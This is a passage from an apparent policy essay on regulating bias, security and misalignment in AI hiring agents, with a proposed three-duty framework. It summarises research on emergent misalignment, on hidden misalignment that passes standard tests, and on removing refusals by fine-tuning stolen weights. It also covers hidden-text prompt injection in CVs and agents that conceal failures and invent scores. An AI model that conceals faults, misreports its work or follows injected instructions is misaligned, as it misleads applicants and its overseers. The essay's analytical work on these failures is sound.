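These examples support naming each failure separately more than merging them, so Qi and colleagues are closer to Khlaaf than they first appear. They disagree with strict separation mainly about who should look at all the failures together. Suppose the hiring agent approves any applicant whose CV contains a certain string of characters, and the string occurs by accident in one in a million CVs. An employer with 10,000 applications a year would expect one such accident in a century, but an applicant who knew the string could use it every time. A team that considered only accidents would probably ignore the flaw.

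Qi and colleagues leave fairness largely to other researchers. A separate argument for including it is that the same experts can sometimes work on both bias and misalignment. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models realistic hiring instructions, with details about the company and sometimes an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, even though the instructions also told them not to discriminate.

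Karvonen and Marks then identified patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and sex, and moved them to a neutral midpoint. The gaps fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. Alignment researchers use similar techniques to look for hidden goals, so a government that put bias and misalignment in unconnected institutes would pay for some of the same expertise twice. But the method requires access to a model's internals, which an employer renting a closed model does not have.

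Integration may also bring political support. In 2021, the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued that people worried about present harms and those worried about advanced AI could back the same policies for different reasons. They called this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The open letter against the third draft of the EU code was roughly such an agreement, since groups from both camps signed it. A coalition like this works best for measures that help all its members, such as access for outside evaluators, and is likely to weaken once they have to divide a fixed budget.

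### Putting discrimination first

CDT Europe argued against giving the failures equal standing. Its 2024 submission on the first draft of the EU code called the draft's priorities "backwards" because they put speculative risks above harms that were already occurring. It predicted that companies would concentrate on whatever the code listed, and asked the drafters either to rank risks by the strength of the evidence or to state that the order was random. It also asked them to add sexual abuse material, invasions of privacy and mass surveillance to the list.

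CDT Europe saw no clear evidence that AI models made cyberattacks and weapons much more likely than existing technology did. Without such evidence, it argued, devoting heavy resources to these risks would be "a poor allocation of providers' limited capacities". It was more tentative about loss of control, asking whether work on it would leave fewer resources for better-documented risks.

This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, but it is weaker after the documented incidents of 2026, which included both unintended behaviour and hacking by AI agents. CDT Europe's own rule, that stronger evidence should mean higher priority, would therefore move loss of control up the list, though not necessarily above discrimination. The incidents were contained, and nobody has shown that they caused the kind of severe harm CDT Europe was asking about.

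CDT Europe also agreed that risk depends on severity as well as likelihood. A 1% chance of harming a million people has the same expected harm as a certainty of harming 10,000. Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to rank loss of control last, although a figure like 1% would need some justification.

One of CDT Europe's less noticed requests would help with all three failures. It asked for model developers to tell firms that build on their models how the models were designed and trained, including what they were optimised to do. A software firm could use this information to look for bias. If it learned that training had rewarded completed tasks, it would also have good reason to check whether the agent marks unfinished tasks as complete.

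### What narrow training can change

A surprising link between the failures appeared in 2025, when researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. In these, an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not warn the user. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), some of whom carried out the experiment, describe it in *Conditional misalignment*.

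The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The code's content alone therefore could not explain the misalignment, and the apparent intention behind the code seemed to matter.

Dubiński and colleagues found that adding ordinary, helpful examples to the training data can hide misalignment rather than remove it. When insecure code made up 20% of the training examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers told it to format its answers as computer code, the rate was 22.3%. They also found misalignment in a model trained on the teaching examples when their questions resembled those examples. A company that ran only the standard questions would have approved both models.

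Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception and discrimination. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. If a model misbehaves at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, their score is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

which is the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. After training on insecure code, the models scored 0.00 on average on the eight questions that researchers usually ask, yet discrimination rose by 0.18. For a model that had discriminated in 10% of its answers, a rise of 0.18 would mean about 26% (0.10 + 0.18 × 0.90).

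The usual questions tracked the overall amount of misbehaviour well but were much worse at identifying its type. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical results on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and relied on language models as judges, so the exact figures may not replicate. But an auditor who saw only one "misalignment score" could easily have missed the discrimination.

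Researchers disagree about why emergent misalignment happens and how robust it is. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the explanation that the model adopts an evil persona. They measured how close each test question was to the training examples in the original model's internal representation, and found that after training the model gave more harmful answers to closer questions (an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness). Presenting the same training content in a different format cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect brittle, and traced one apparent fix to differences in the length of the training answers. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the newest models that Domingues and colleagues tested, barely changed, though their training method may have had little effect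 on its unusual design.

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), even models trained only on well-behaved examples applied the behaviour they had learned in situations where it was wrong. Their failure rates on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. For instance, a model that learned to consider a patient's sex when suggesting medical tests, where it matters, might also consider an applicant's sex when scoring CVs.

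This research gives lawmakers a good reason to require new tests for bias, security and misalignment after any fine-tuning, whatever its purpose. If the software firm retrains its hiring agent to write better database code, it should compare callback rates again. The research does not justify a single test for all three, since single scores missed the discrimination. It also does not make every coding flaw a form of misalignment, since a careless programmer can leave a security hole in the agent's software without changing the model's behaviour.

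### Stolen and altered models

A developer may spend months training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief who copies the model's weights can undo much of that work. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on small amounts of data made models less likely to refuse. Qi and colleagues call security a precondition for safety because safeguards are of little use if an adversary can disable them.

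Liability law may not fill the gap. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company with good safeguards might escape liability when a user gets around them, because the user's act could break the legal link between the company and the harm. Courts also have no settled standard for what a developer should do to prevent such attacks. Article 55 of the AI Act therefore sensibly puts protecting a model and reducing its systemic risks in the same list of duties. A law could go further and require every alignment test report to identify the exact model version tested, so that nobody relies on the result after someone has altered the weights.

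Even a perfect defence against thieves would not stop the hiring agent from inventing scores, and security measures can make other problems worse. Qi and colleagues point out that training a model to withstand attacks can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* adds that it can reduce fairness. The employer might cause similar problems by automatically rejecting every CV with hidden text. Hidden text can include image descriptions for blind readers, so the filter could reject applicants, including disabled people, who had made their CVs accessible.

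### Preferences that show up as bias

A model may also have a preference that nobody gave it and that looks like ordinary bias from outside. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that language models form coherent value systems, which grow stronger as models get larger. Some of the preferences researchers have found are disturbing, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's preferences affect its work. Seven models chose consistently between outcomes such as saving lives in one country or another. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges preferred the text written for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable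 from chance. Urging the models to try hard, however, produced the better text 76.8% of the time.

So a preference that a model expresses in a questionnaire doesn't necessarily motivate it to do better work. But a hiring agent chooses between people directly, which is closer to the questionnaire than to an essay competition. Zhou and Ackerman cite other research in which models' advice on charitable donations did follow their preferences.

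A model's preferences about work could also matter. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then do them. The models avoided tedium and picked shorter tasks when the work was dull. If a hiring agent skimmed long, repetitive CVs to avoid tedium, older applicants would probably suffer most because they have more jobs to list. An auditor would see age bias even though the agent had no attitude to age.

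*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models preferred CVs they had written to ones written by people, even after the researchers controlled for quality. This would disadvantage any group that uses AI less to write applications.

In many countries, discrimination law can deal with such cases without a court deciding whether a model has preferences, because an unjustified difference in results may be enough to establish discrimination. But the right fix depends on the cause. If a hiring agent gives older applicants lower scores because it skims long documents, the employer could close the age gap by adjusting those scores, but the agent would still skim long documents in its next job. A bias test can therefore be an inexpensive way to detect possible misalignment, if somebody investigates the cause. Asking the agent to explain its decisions is not enough, since Karvonen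 and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions. A model may also have hidden preferences even when callback rates are equal, because those preferences may have nothing to do with the groups an auditor compares.

### A shared framework with three duties

Lawmakers could use these links without merging the failures into one category. For the hiring agent, a law might create one framework with three duties, each with its own test and a named person responsible for it.

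| | Bias | Security failure | Misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | Find and reduce unjustified differences between groups | Stop applicants' text from changing the agent's instructions | Ensure that the agent reports truthfully what it did |
| Test | Selection rates at each stage every month; paired CVs under the employer's real instructions | 400 hidden-text attacks before release, with new ones every quarter | 1,000 unreadable CVs, with reports checked against a log the agent cannot edit |
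| Who answers for it | Employer's head of recruitment | Software firm's head of security | Software firm's head of engineering |
| Who receives reports | Equality regulator | Cybersecurity authority | AI regulator and the model's developer |

The employer is responsible for bias because it sets the hiring criteria and holds the results, though the software firm would still have to examine its training data and share its findings. The software firm is responsible for security and misalignment because it can change how the agent reads files and records its work. The AI company that trained the model would have to help if the model were the cause.

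The employer and the software firm would share a description of the conditions the agent is meant for, a record of every change to it, and one place to report incidents. Any fine-tuning or new model would trigger all three tests. Each incident would go to all three people within a day and could have more than one label.

Suppose hidden text in a job application tells the agent to reject everyone who attended a women's college. The head of security would block the attack, but might not think about the women the agent had already turned away. With a shared report, the head of recruitment would learn of the incident and could have those women's applications read again. The head of engineering would check whether the agent had recorded the hidden instruction or concealed it.

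### What the design costs and misses

There are no good figures on how much work such a framework would take, so these are invented. Suppose the shared records and test environment take 20 working days to set up, the bias test 10 days, and the security and misalignment tests 15 days each.

| Arrangement | Working days |
| --- | --- |
| Three separate laws, each with its own records | 3 × 20 + 40 = 100 |
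| Shared framework with three duties | 20 + 40 = 60 |
| General "trustworthy AI" duty, all three tests | 20 + 40 = 60 |
| General "trustworthy AI" duty, bias test only | 20 + 10 = 30 |

On these figures, the general duty is cheaper than the shared framework only if the company leaves out tests, and leaving them out could harm applicants. If 1% of 10,000 CVs will not open and the agent conceals 27.5% of those faults, about 28 applicants a year will get an invented score. The 27.5% is the lowest rate of concealment Guo and colleagues found with a broken file reader. The software firm can run its two tests once and give the results to every customer, so a small employer would not have to repeat them.

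One advantage of a general duty is that it covers failures nobody has listed. The hiring agent might be fair, secure and honest and still reject good applicants because it misreads dates. None of the three duties clearly covers that. A sensible law would add a short fourth duty to report and correct serious harm from any other cause, though regulators would find it harder to enforce than the other three.

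The framework also needs somebody to settle conflicts, such as whether a filter for hidden text is worth the harm to applicants with accessible CVs. If the head of security decides alone, the filter will probably stay. The employer should decide and record the reasons, because it chose to use the agent and has to answer to the applicants. In a company with one personnel officer, that person may have to do most of this work, and the responsibilities will be separate mainly on paper.

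An employer can do little about a loss of control that begins at the AI company, so addressing that risk requires separate duties for the model's developer.
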